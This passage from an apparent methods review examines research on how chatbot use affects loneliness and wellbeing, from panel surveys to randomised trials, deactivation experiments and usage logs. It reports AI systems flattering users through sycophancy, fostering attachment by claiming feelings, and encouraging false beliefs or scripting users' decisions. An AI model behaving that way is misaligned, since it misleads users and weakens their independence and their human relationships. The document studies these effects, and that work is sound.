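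"Predicts" is too strong a word for h, which links two sets of answers from the same survey. A user might lose a job in March, feel miserable by April and start spending every evening with a chatbot in May. A survey in September would record heavy engagement and low wellbeing, just as it would if the chatbot had caused the misery. Controlling for wellbeing a year earlier wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the user was fine then.

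A model in which wellbeing₂ influences engagement₂, rather than the reverse, would also explain the pattern. If both versions allow each earlier score to influence each later one, they always fit the data equally well, so no statistical test can distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues' equation for later engagement also leaves out earlier wellbeing, so their model does not test whether unhappy users go on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn's panel supports that direction more firmly than the reverse.

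A second set of equations tested whether chatbots displace human company. More intense engagement was associated with less time spent with other people in person (−0.17), and more time with people was associated with higher wellbeing (0.14 to 0.15). The product of these coefficients gives an indirect link between engagement and wellbeing of about −0.02. All three measures come from the later survey, and the researchers had not asked about time with people in the earlier one. They can therefore show that heavy users spent less time with people than lighter users did, but not whether that time had fallen since the earlier survey.

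To examine the timing problem, the researchers simulated each person's engagement at a point between the surveys, as a weighted average of the two measured values plus noise, and used it in place of later engagement. The link with wellbeing stayed negative at every weighting but weakened as more weight fell on the earlier survey, so it was weakest when engagement clearly came first. This pattern would be expected if low wellbeing drove engagement, but also if chatbots did harm that faded within months. The simulation cannot separate these explanations because it adds no information about what happened during the year.

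These results don't rule out harm to the users. The p-value for j implies a margin of error that runs from about −0.12 to about +0.06, and surveys a year apart could miss an effect that comes and goes. The study would have been much more informative with a third survey and the same questions about human company in every survey. The researchers recommend more waves or continuous records of use. They had no information about changes to Character.AI's models during the study, and they changed their main question about companionship between the surveys.

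### Forecasting problematic use

Sometimes researchers only need a forecast. For example, a company that wants to offer help to users at risk can use a warning sign even if it doesn't cause the problem.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024 on social and emotional uses of AI. Of the 149 who finished the experiment, 114 completed the survey a year later. At the end of the experiment, participants had rated four motives for using AI: escape from problems, social contact, entertainment and practical help. The later survey measured problematic use, meaning use that a person has trouble controlling and that interferes with the rest of their life.

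All four motives predicted problematic use a year later. People one standard deviation higher in overall motivation scored about 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale of problematic use. The links for individual motives ranged from 0.20 for practical motives to 0.33 for social ones, but they aren't a reliable ranking because about half of the participants gave the lowest possible ratings for escape and social contact, and more than a third gave the highest possible ratings for practical help.

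The team rightly measured motives before problematic use, but it did not measure problematic use in 2024. The highly motivated participants may already have had as much trouble controlling their use then as in 2025. Motives were also very stable, with a correlation of 0.75 across the year. The results could come entirely from lasting differences between people, as in the invented example of chatbot use and loneliness. This matters less for forecasting problematic use than for explaining it, though a company would still want to know whether it was predicting a new problem or detecting an existing one.

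Suh and colleagues then asked why motives and problematic use were linked. Using AI for emotional purposes accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for how often people used AI. The researchers acknowledge that they measured these purposes in the same survey as the outcome, which creates the same ambiguity as in Zhang and colleagues' study. The measures probably also overlap, so part of the 77% may come from people giving the same answer twice. One of the two questions about emotional purposes was whether people used AI "to manage my feelings", and the original scale of problematic use covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

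Severe problems were also rare. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The study is therefore much more informative about mild differences in self-control among ordinary users than about the few whose use seriously disrupts their lives.

### Comparing one change with another

When a study has only two waves, researchers can still remove lasting differences between people by working with changes. Suppose that

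wellbeing = personal level + wave effect + b × use + error,

where the personal level is the same at both waves and the wave effect is the same for everyone. Subtracting the first wave from the second removes the personal level:

change in wellbeing = change in wave effect + b × change in use + change in error.

This calculation does not reveal which change came first, but it does prevent a permanently lonely heavy user from distorting the estimate.

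A result from a single survey may not hold when researchers look at changes in the same people over time. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. In the cross-sectional analysis, asking ChatGPT questions or seeking its advice was linked to greater loneliness and, through it, to lower wellbeing. This indirect link disappeared in the longitudinal analysis, which related changes in the variables to one another. The researchers suggest that the effect may be short-lived. A simpler explanation is that lonelier people ask ChatGPT more questions, but asking more questions doesn't make them lonelier. Or too few people may have changed their habits within six months for an effect to show.

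Using ChatGPT to program, by contrast, was linked to falling wellbeing over the six months, and loneliness did not explain the link. But the study examined seven kinds of use. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95⁷). The programming result needs confirmation in another panel before anyone relies on it.

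Unlike the other panels, Anthropic's study of Claude users includes records of actual use. The survey covered life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a small fall in capability was the only significant change over the six months. In March, neither time spent on the Claude website nor the number of conversations was clearly linked to any of the four measures.

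Changes in use had little connection with changes in wellbeing either. 凤凰网 reports that people whose use of Claude increased came to feel slightly more capable, but this doesn't support its conclusion that AI is not to blame for the overall fall, because the comparison is only with other Claude users, whose use didn't rise. If using an assistant makes people feel less capable regardless of the amount, the loss appears in the wave effect, which everyone shares. Like the game publishers' logs, the records also don't show whether users switched to a competitor.

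Anthropic had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, which it would need to find out whether Claude caused the decline. 虎嗅网 reports that the company says it cannot tell whether AI was responsible, and that it points to the timing of the second survey, because many young people start a course or a job in September. Claude also became less prone to flattering users between spring and September.

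People's idea of what it means to be capable may also be changing. In interviews with 535 of the participants, 80% said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, and 15% described a skill that had declined. Those who had lost a skill or handed it over to AI did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other participants rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. Of the new skills participants described, 69% depended at least partly on AI, compared with 39% of the existing skills they had improved.

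If Anthropic is right, someone's self-rating could stay the same for years while their ability without AI declined. The question doesn't specify whether C, in Mondal and Bhardwaj's definition of usefulness, is a person's capability with the assistant or without it. Having participants complete a short test without AI in each wave would settle this, but the study didn't test skills.

### Surveying different people each time

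In a repeated cross-section, researchers survey a new sample each time, so they don't have to find anyone again, but they can't track how individuals change. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it did. The researchers filled quotas for age, gender and language region so that both samples would resemble the Swiss population.

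The questions were about using AI to make decisions in seven situations. The share of respondents who found this "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. This is good evidence that Swiss opinion of AI had become less favorable, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT was the reason, since press coverage and political debate about AI also grew a lot over those months.

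The surveys show almost nothing about who changed their minds. If we treat the rise from 23% to 30% as answers to one question from an unchanging population, it is consistent with anywhere from 7% to 53% of people changing sides. The minimum is 7% if some people turned against AI and nobody moved the other way. The maximum is 53% if all of the original 23% came round to AI while a different 30% turned against it. A panel would distinguish between these cases, and could also show whether the people who turned against AI had tried ChatGPT.

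Anonymous surveys like these can't support the lagged models or change scores that the panel studies used, because they have no earlier score for any respondent. They also need more people to measure the average change with the same precision. If people's answers at the two waves correlate at 0.6, a panel needs only 40% as many people per wave as a repeated cross-section, provided that the same people take part both times.

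## Randomised experiments lasting weeks

The panel studies could not establish whether chatbots make people lonelier, because participants chose how much to use them. In a randomised experiment, the researchers decide that instead. In most experiments so far, they have assigned people a chatbot, or one version of a chatbot, for three to five weeks, but in one they took AI away from people who already used it.

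### Assigning people a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The assigned conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever conditions they were assigned.

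Only the null result is evidence about cause, because random assignment made the nine groups alike but did not make heavy users similar to light users. Suppose that the chatbot has no effect on anyone, that half the people in every group are lonely, and that lonely people talk to it for ten minutes a day while the others talk for four. Every group then averages seven minutes a day and has the same level of loneliness, so a comparison of the groups correctly finds no effect. But a comparison of heavy and light users finds a strong link between use and loneliness, because all the ten-minute users are lonely and none of the four-minute users are.

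Comparing only the heavy users in different groups doesn't help. If an engaging voice drew lonely people into long conversations and text did not, heavy users of the voice would be lonelier than heavy users of text, even if the voice made no one lonelier. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by giving a random half of the participants a daily limit.

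Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the null result applies only to the difference between voice and text, not to whether people would have been better off with neither. With about 327 people for each way of interacting, the earlier sample-size formula implies an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, which is more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. Adjusting for people's starting scores would raise that chance, but the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

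In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot or, as a control, word games for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health. Word games are a sensible comparison because they also take up time and give people a regular task. But with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

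*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-week experiment. Suh and colleagues surveyed its participants again a year later. Of the 149 people who finished the experiment, 89 had agreed to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters such as stress at work. The other 60 carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 64). Dependence on AI rose by about the same amount in both groups.

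The attachment result is weak evidence. The researchers suggested befriending the AI as one of the daily activities, and they asked the active group about its assigned AI but the comparison group about AI in general. They balanced the groups on gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions, but the active group still began the study less satisfied with AI (3.41 against 3.73 out of 5), so some of its later rise in satisfaction may have been a return to normal. About a quarter of the participants also dropped out.

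### How strongly the AI seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's behaviour much more precisely. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers. Such a model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a further list of numbers, on pairs of replies in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

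steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector.

The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At λ = 1 the model was warm, made jokes and claimed to have feelings and experiences, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. They used steering because users can get a model to abandon written instructions, although those would have been simpler. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a change of manner, models following written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

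Each of the 2,028 participants in the month-long trial kept the same setting throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to either discuss emotional topics or debate British policy, and to use a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. The table compares people given the relationship-seeking settings (0.5 and 1) with people given the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1).

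| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI | Change in the difference over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.4 on average | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was (0–100) | +0.2 on average, not significant | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | +10.3 on average | Shrank |
| Sadness that the conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 on average | Grew |
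| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 at the end | – |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 at the end | – |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 at the end, not significant | – |

The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement shrank because people tired of them and got used to the relationship-avoiding versions, in roughly equal measure. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, these changes narrowed the gap by nearly 7 points.

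The moderately warm model, at the 0.5 setting, was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. People liked the full-strength version less. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have missed this peak. This matters in practice because the typical model released in 2025 was, by the researchers' estimate, about as relationship-seeking as a setting of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme.

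Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. These ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions of the AI, and the gap between the warm and cold versions widened by roughly 0.9 points a week. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily growing attachment.

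Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment without relying on people to describe their own feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. 44% of participants still said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100).

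The goodbye test doesn't separate affection from politeness very well. Many people given the coldest version also said goodbye, and overall the relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. In a separate study, 1,506 people had hardly any contact with the AI, talking to it in one session and answering a follow-up survey a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, roughly 28% did so after a single session, so a good part of the 44% is probably politeness. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single session, and those who reached the end of the month may have been keener on the AI to begin with.

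The null result on health is more precise than those in the smaller experiments. The confidence intervals run from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.02 to +0.10 for social health, so a large average difference between warm and cold versions over four weeks is very unlikely. But both groups used an AI, so whether a month of conversations was better than none can only be judged by comparison with the single-session study, which wasn't randomised.

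The topic was randomised, and people who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.033). In the non-randomised comparison, emotional conversations left people about as well off as a single session did, while political conversations left them somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took time that people could have spent on something more beneficial.

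Averages may hide a minority who fare badly. The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking for the AI fell while their sadness at parting rose. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. The estimate was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The classification depends only on whether each score rose or fell, so it includes people whose feelings hardly changed. It is far from a diagnosis, but the pattern is worth following for longer.

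### Training on first impressions

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings of single exchanges. Kirk and colleagues argue that this rewards behaviour whose appeal wears off. In their trial, first-session ratings would have overstated the later advantage of relationship-seeking by a factor of almost three.

The error could change which model a developer releases. Suppose a company must choose between making its assistant warmer and making it clearer. Users would consistently rate the clearer version 7 points above the current one, but would rate the warmer version 11 points above it on the first day and 4 points above it after a month. The company would choose warmth if it used the first-day ratings and clarity if it used the later ones.

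The relationship-seeking versions were still rated higher at the twentieth session, so the trial doesn't show that users eventually prefer a colder AI. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close after about twelve more sessions, but it could just as well have levelled off. Collecting ratings later would solve only part of the problem. A developer who relied on ratings from the final week would still favour the warmer versions and would have no measure of the sadness at parting or the increased desire for AI companionship.

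### An AI that keeps agreeing

The relationship-seeking versions also agreed with users more. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the steered model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Agreement may therefore have caused some of the effects attributed to warmth.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied agreement separately. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. All three AIs used the same version of GPT-4o and the same instructions on tone, but responded differently to the user's opinions. Over three weeks, people in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics in which the user might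 be doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because automatic agreement could do most harm there.

People given the sycophantic AI still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people given the neutral AI (adjusted p = 0.034). They also rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (adjusted p = 0.022), a difference equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. They spent no less time with other people, and the groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well people felt others understood them.

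Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a fall in social satisfaction, but the comparison with the neutral AI can't show whether satisfaction fell in the sycophantic group or rose in the neutral one. A neutral AI that laid out several sides of a quarrel might have helped people get on with their friends. The group without AI could have settled this, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and the questions about social satisfaction were in the weekly ones. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because people were more satisfied with their social lives after using the neutral AI than after using the sycophantic one, but the comparison can't show whether the sycophantic AI did damage.

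The researchers think people in the sycophantic group became less satisfied with the people in their lives because the AI made them feel almost as understood as those people did. In the neutral group, people rated how understood they felt by others 0.56 points higher than how understood they felt by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. For example, someone who had argued with a friend that week might have felt both less understood by other people and less satisfied with them.

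The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and lasted all three weeks. This is good evidence that the difference persists, but not that it grows. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the AI, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the feeling declined, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. The two trials used different models and different questions, and half of the people in the British trial were debating policy, so it's hard to say which pattern is more typical.

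People tend to choose the sycophantic AI after using it only briefly. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people exchange a few messages with each of the three AIs, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. If a company let users pick their assistant's personality after a short trial, many would probably pick a sycophantic one.

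### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach in the deactivation experiment introduced earlier. Between May and July 2026, they assigned 306 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The control group's day without AI made the two groups' experiences more alike, as the control group's week of deactivation did in the Facebook and Instagram experiment.

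Most participants used ChatGPT chiefly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Giving it up for two weeks nevertheless affected their social lives:

| Outcome during the fourteen days | Effect in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
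| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, after adjusting for several tests |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap widened over time |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly, which makes the result more believable in one respect. Participants knew they had given up AI, and if they had just been trying to please the researchers, one might expect them to report feeling better in every way.

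The loneliness estimate is imprecise. Its p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 or more, although measuring people repeatedly gave them more precision than a single comparison would. When a study is too small to detect a modest effect reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, so a repeat of the experiment could easily find an effect half this size. More people also left the control group than the treatment group, which could have distorted the comparison.

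Zhao and colleagues think that AI assistants displace ordinary contact with people, including the small favours and questions that come up during a task. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. But only 7.7% of the written comments mentioned asking people for help that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from devices, which might happen after giving up any app. Displacement is a plausible explanation, but these comments don't show that it accounts for most of the effect.

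Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely (−0.16) and also felt more competent and more in control of their lives (both +0.18). They said they were using AI less than the control group. Recorded use was also lower among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data, but the differences were far from significant. The same mismatch between reported and recorded use appeared after the 2018 Facebook experiment. People may have formed social habits that lasted after they went back to AI, or the experience may have changed how they judged their own use and feelings. There was no later follow-up to show how long these differences lasted.

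The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021), but did not vary significantly with daily time spent on AI (p = 0.97). One possible explanation is that people hand more of their routine to an assistant over the years, so removing it changes more of their day. But the researchers did not assign when people opened their accounts. People who signed up early may differ in their jobs, age or interest in technology, and those who later lost interest would not have qualified for the study. The result is a good reason to expect that a trial of new users would miss something, but it doesn't show that the social harm of AI grows with each year of use.

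### People who do not follow their assignment

Among participants who finished the study, about a fifth of those assigned to give up AI for two weeks used it during those two weeks. Leaving them out of the analysis would undo the benefit of random assignment.

Suppose researchers ask 100 people to give up AI and 80 of them manage it. These 80 would normally average 3 on a loneliness scale. The other 20 rely on AI for company, can't give it up, and average 5. A control group with the same mix of people averages 3.4. If giving up AI has no effect, the 80 who managed it will still average 3, and comparing them with the control group would wrongly suggest that giving up AI had reduced loneliness by 0.4.

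An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing everyone in the groups they were assigned to, whatever they did next. In the example, both groups average 3.4, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. Zhao and colleagues had planned this analysis in advance. Their main estimates come from a related model that uses all the survey waves, but they report that the planned method gave similar results.

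Intention-to-treat estimates measure the effect of being asked, and paid, to give up AI. That is smaller than the effect of giving it up if some people don't go through with it. Suppose now that giving up AI reduces loneliness by 0.5 in the 80 people who do it. They average 2.5, the other 20 still average 5, and the whole group averages 3.0. The intention-to-treat effect is 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4. Researchers can recover the effect on compliers, the people who give up AI if assigned to and otherwise don't, with

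complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference between the groups in the share who gave up AI.

Here that is −0.4 ÷ 0.8 = −0.5, which is correct. Comparing the 80 directly with the control group would have given −0.9.

In the ChatGPT experiment, 81% of the people who finished in the fourteen-day group complied fully. Dividing −0.10 by 0.81 gives a rough complier effect of about −0.12. Counting everyone who dropped out of that group as non-compliant lowers the share to 70% and gives −0.14. Both estimates assume that hardly anyone in the control group gave up AI for two weeks.

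They also assume that assignment affected loneliness only by making people give up AI completely, which is doubtful. Someone who broke the rules once on the twelfth day had still gone eleven days without AI and may have gained almost as much as a full complier. In that case, dividing by 0.81 exaggerates the effect. The bonus for complying may also be a problem, because it was $80 in one group and $5.71 in the other. Compliance is also hard to observe, since the researchers could detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone but had to rely on participants' reports for other assistants' phone apps.

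The formula is little help when assignment barely changed who used the technology. In HomeNet's abandoned trial, the share of households with internet access differed between the groups by only 10 percentage points. Kiesler and colleagues would have had to divide any effect of assignment by 0.10, making both the estimate and its margin of error ten times as large. As more people in control groups start using AI on their own, trials of it could have the same problem.

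Differences in compliance can also make AI seem to affect groups of users differently when it doesn't. If giving up AI reduces loneliness by 0.12 in both older and younger people, but 90% of the older people comply and only 50% of the younger, the intention-to-treat effects will be −0.11 and −0.06. Researchers who compare groups should therefore report each group's compliance rate.

### Giving AI and taking it away

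An experiment that takes AI away from users measures something different from one that gives it to people who have never used it, even if researchers run both perfectly. If taking AI away makes users slightly less lonely, it doesn't follow that giving it to non-users would make them slightly lonelier.

The example of the junior engineer from the first section shows why. After a year with a coding assistant, the engineer scores 70 on a test with its help and 45 without it, and would have scored 55 if the company had never provided it. Taking the assistant away in December lowers the score by 25 points, but having it for the year raised the score by only 15 compared with never having it. The 10-point difference is the skill that the engineer lost or failed to acquire, which a two-week break doesn't restore.

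The same could be true of social life. Someone who stops using ChatGPT for two weeks doesn't return to the life they had before it existed. They may have lost touch with a colleague they used to ask for help, and their employer may now expect them to work at a pace only possible with AI. A break could then feel worse than never having started. It could also feel better if people enjoy the novelty and take up social habits they wouldn't keep up for a year.

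The two kinds of experiment also involve different people. A deactivation experiment needs existing users, who presumably took up AI because they expected to benefit. An experiment that introduces AI needs people who don't already use it, who are becoming scarce. Zhao and colleagues expect deactivation experiments to become more necessary for this reason. Even the trials that assigned a chatbot mostly gave one to people who already used AI. In the British trial, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

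This helps to explain why the trials that assigned a chatbot found little effect on loneliness, while the one that took AI away found some. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI, so any effect common to all of them would cancel out. Guingrich and Graziano had a control group without a chatbot but too few people to detect an effect as small as 0.1. Zhao and colleagues removed nearly all use of AI assistants, including for work, where other people might otherwise have helped. The results are compatible, but none of the trials measured the effect of taking up AI and using it for several years.

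### Whom the rules select

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and use Chrome as their main browser. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The final sample was 625 people, about 8% of those screened.

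Each rule had a practical purpose but narrows the group that the result describes. The 15-minute minimum excludes occasional users, who would have had little to give up. The Chrome rule made it possible to install the blocking software, but it excludes people who use another browser and probably many who use AI only on a phone.

The payment rule matters most because it affects who agrees to give up AI. A freelance translator who earns several hundred dollars a week with the help of AI has little reason to give it up for $40. Someone with a disability who depends on an assistant to read or write letters might refuse at any price, as might a person who is very attached to a chatbot. As with the payments for leaving Facebook, the people who accept are probably those who can most easily do without, along with some who already wanted to cut down. The direction of the resulting error is unknown.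 The experiment may overstate the social benefits of giving up AI if AI mainly gives the translator more time for family and friends, and understate them if it has replaced most of the attached user's human company.

The trials that assigned a chatbot selected people in other ways. Chandra and colleagues recruited lonelier people, hoping to see larger effects. They also tried to fill half of each group with people who had a mental health condition, so that the groups would be comparable. Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues matched their samples to the national population on age, gender and ethnicity. These samples represent the average adult better, but all the participants were willing to talk to an AI several times a week for pay, and the British trial excluded anyone under 18.

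Random assignment doesn't correct any of this, because it happens after people have agreed to take part. In future deactivation experiments, researchers could learn more about the people whom a fixed payment excludes. They could ask everyone for the lowest sum they would accept, as in the 2018 Facebook experiment, and then pay some of those who named high sums. This would be expensive, because the people for whom AI matters most would cost the most to recruit.

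## Usage logs and changes to the AI during a study

Usage logs cover everyone who uses a service, including people who ignore surveys and people who would refuse to join a deactivation experiment, such as a freelance translator who would never give up AI for $40 a week. The logs record when each person used the service, and automatic classifiers can sort the conversations by content. Researchers can therefore see behaviour change from week to week, but they can seldom see why. One possible reason is that the company has replaced the AI.

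### What logs record

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied people who talk to ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, identified people whose voice messages put them among the 1,000 heaviest users on a given day and followed them until the end of the study. They used a random sample of voice users as controls. The same team also ran the four-week experiment that Fang and colleagues reported.

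A language model answered questions about each conversation, such as whether the user sounded lonely or whether the assistant called the user "honey". The researchers kept only the answers, and nobody read the conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. To reduce costs, twenty narrower ones ran only if a related broad one had found something. The team made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations in total.

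Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, some more than twice as often. A few people accounted for much of this. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority triggered a typical classifier in almost none of their conversations, while a small number triggered it in more than half. If 95 of every 100 users trigger it in 1% of their conversations and the other five in 50%, the average is about 3.5%, which matches neither group. A survey of 100 people would include only about five of the users who matter most.

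Phang and colleagues also followed individuals for three months. For each heavy user with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to the daily figures. The trend was flat or downward for most users, but upward for some. They could not tell whether the AI's behaviour or events in people's lives caused these trends.

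Some of the rising lines are probably due to chance. A user might have three conversations on each of 14 days, spread evenly over three months, with a constant 20% chance of triggering a classifier. About one time in three, that user's fitted line would still rise or fall by more than 20 percentage points over the period. The way people entered the study could also tilt the lines downwards, because they joined on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If such days tend to be emotional, users' later conversations will look calmer even if the users haven't changed.

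Comparing different kinds of use in logs is also risky, because the people who choose each kind may differ. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, voice conversations triggered most emotion classifiers three to ten times as often as text ones. But when Phang and colleagues applied the classifiers to the experiment, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the assistant's messages triggered them more often in text. The gap in the logs therefore probably has more to do with who chooses voice, and what they want to talk about, than with any effect of voice itself.

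### What logs miss

OpenAI did not collect much of the information about ChatGPT users that researchers would want, such as their gender or how familiar they already were with AI. Usage logs also don't show why someone went from 40 messages a week to none. That person may have found a partner, lost a job or switched to another chatbot.

People who are attached to an AI may be especially likely to switch platforms when it changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people with ChatGPT companions who respond to disruptive updates by writing new instructions or moving the companion to another platform. A relationship that had moved would appear in OpenAI's logs to have ended.

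Logs also stop when people quit using the AI. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey in Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers could still ask these people how they were doing, but a study based only on the platform's logs would have had no further information about them.

Linking logs to surveys, with people's consent, fills some of these gaps. Phang and colleagues did this for about 400 heavy users. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend also sought support and expressed affection in more of their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers were measuring something real. However, the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed voice users who never visited the site.

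### A rise in worrying conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might encourage false beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or script important personal decisions. The first section described this Anthropic analysis's finding on user ratings. They call what they measured "disempowerment potential" because a single transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next.

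The main analysis covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, encouraging false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The overall rate would therefore rise if people simply began to ask Claude more about their relationships.

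One week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To study change over a longer period, the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They classified 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, taking the same number from each full month. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. Changes in the users, the model or the mix of people giving feedback could each explain the increase.

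A change in the mix of conversations almost certainly explains part of the rise in disempowerment potential. Fewer of the later ratings concerned software, and more concerned the riskiest topics. But disempowerment potential also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole rise. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as Claude improved, people may also have sent fewer complaints about ordinary failures, leaving other conversations as a larger share of the total.

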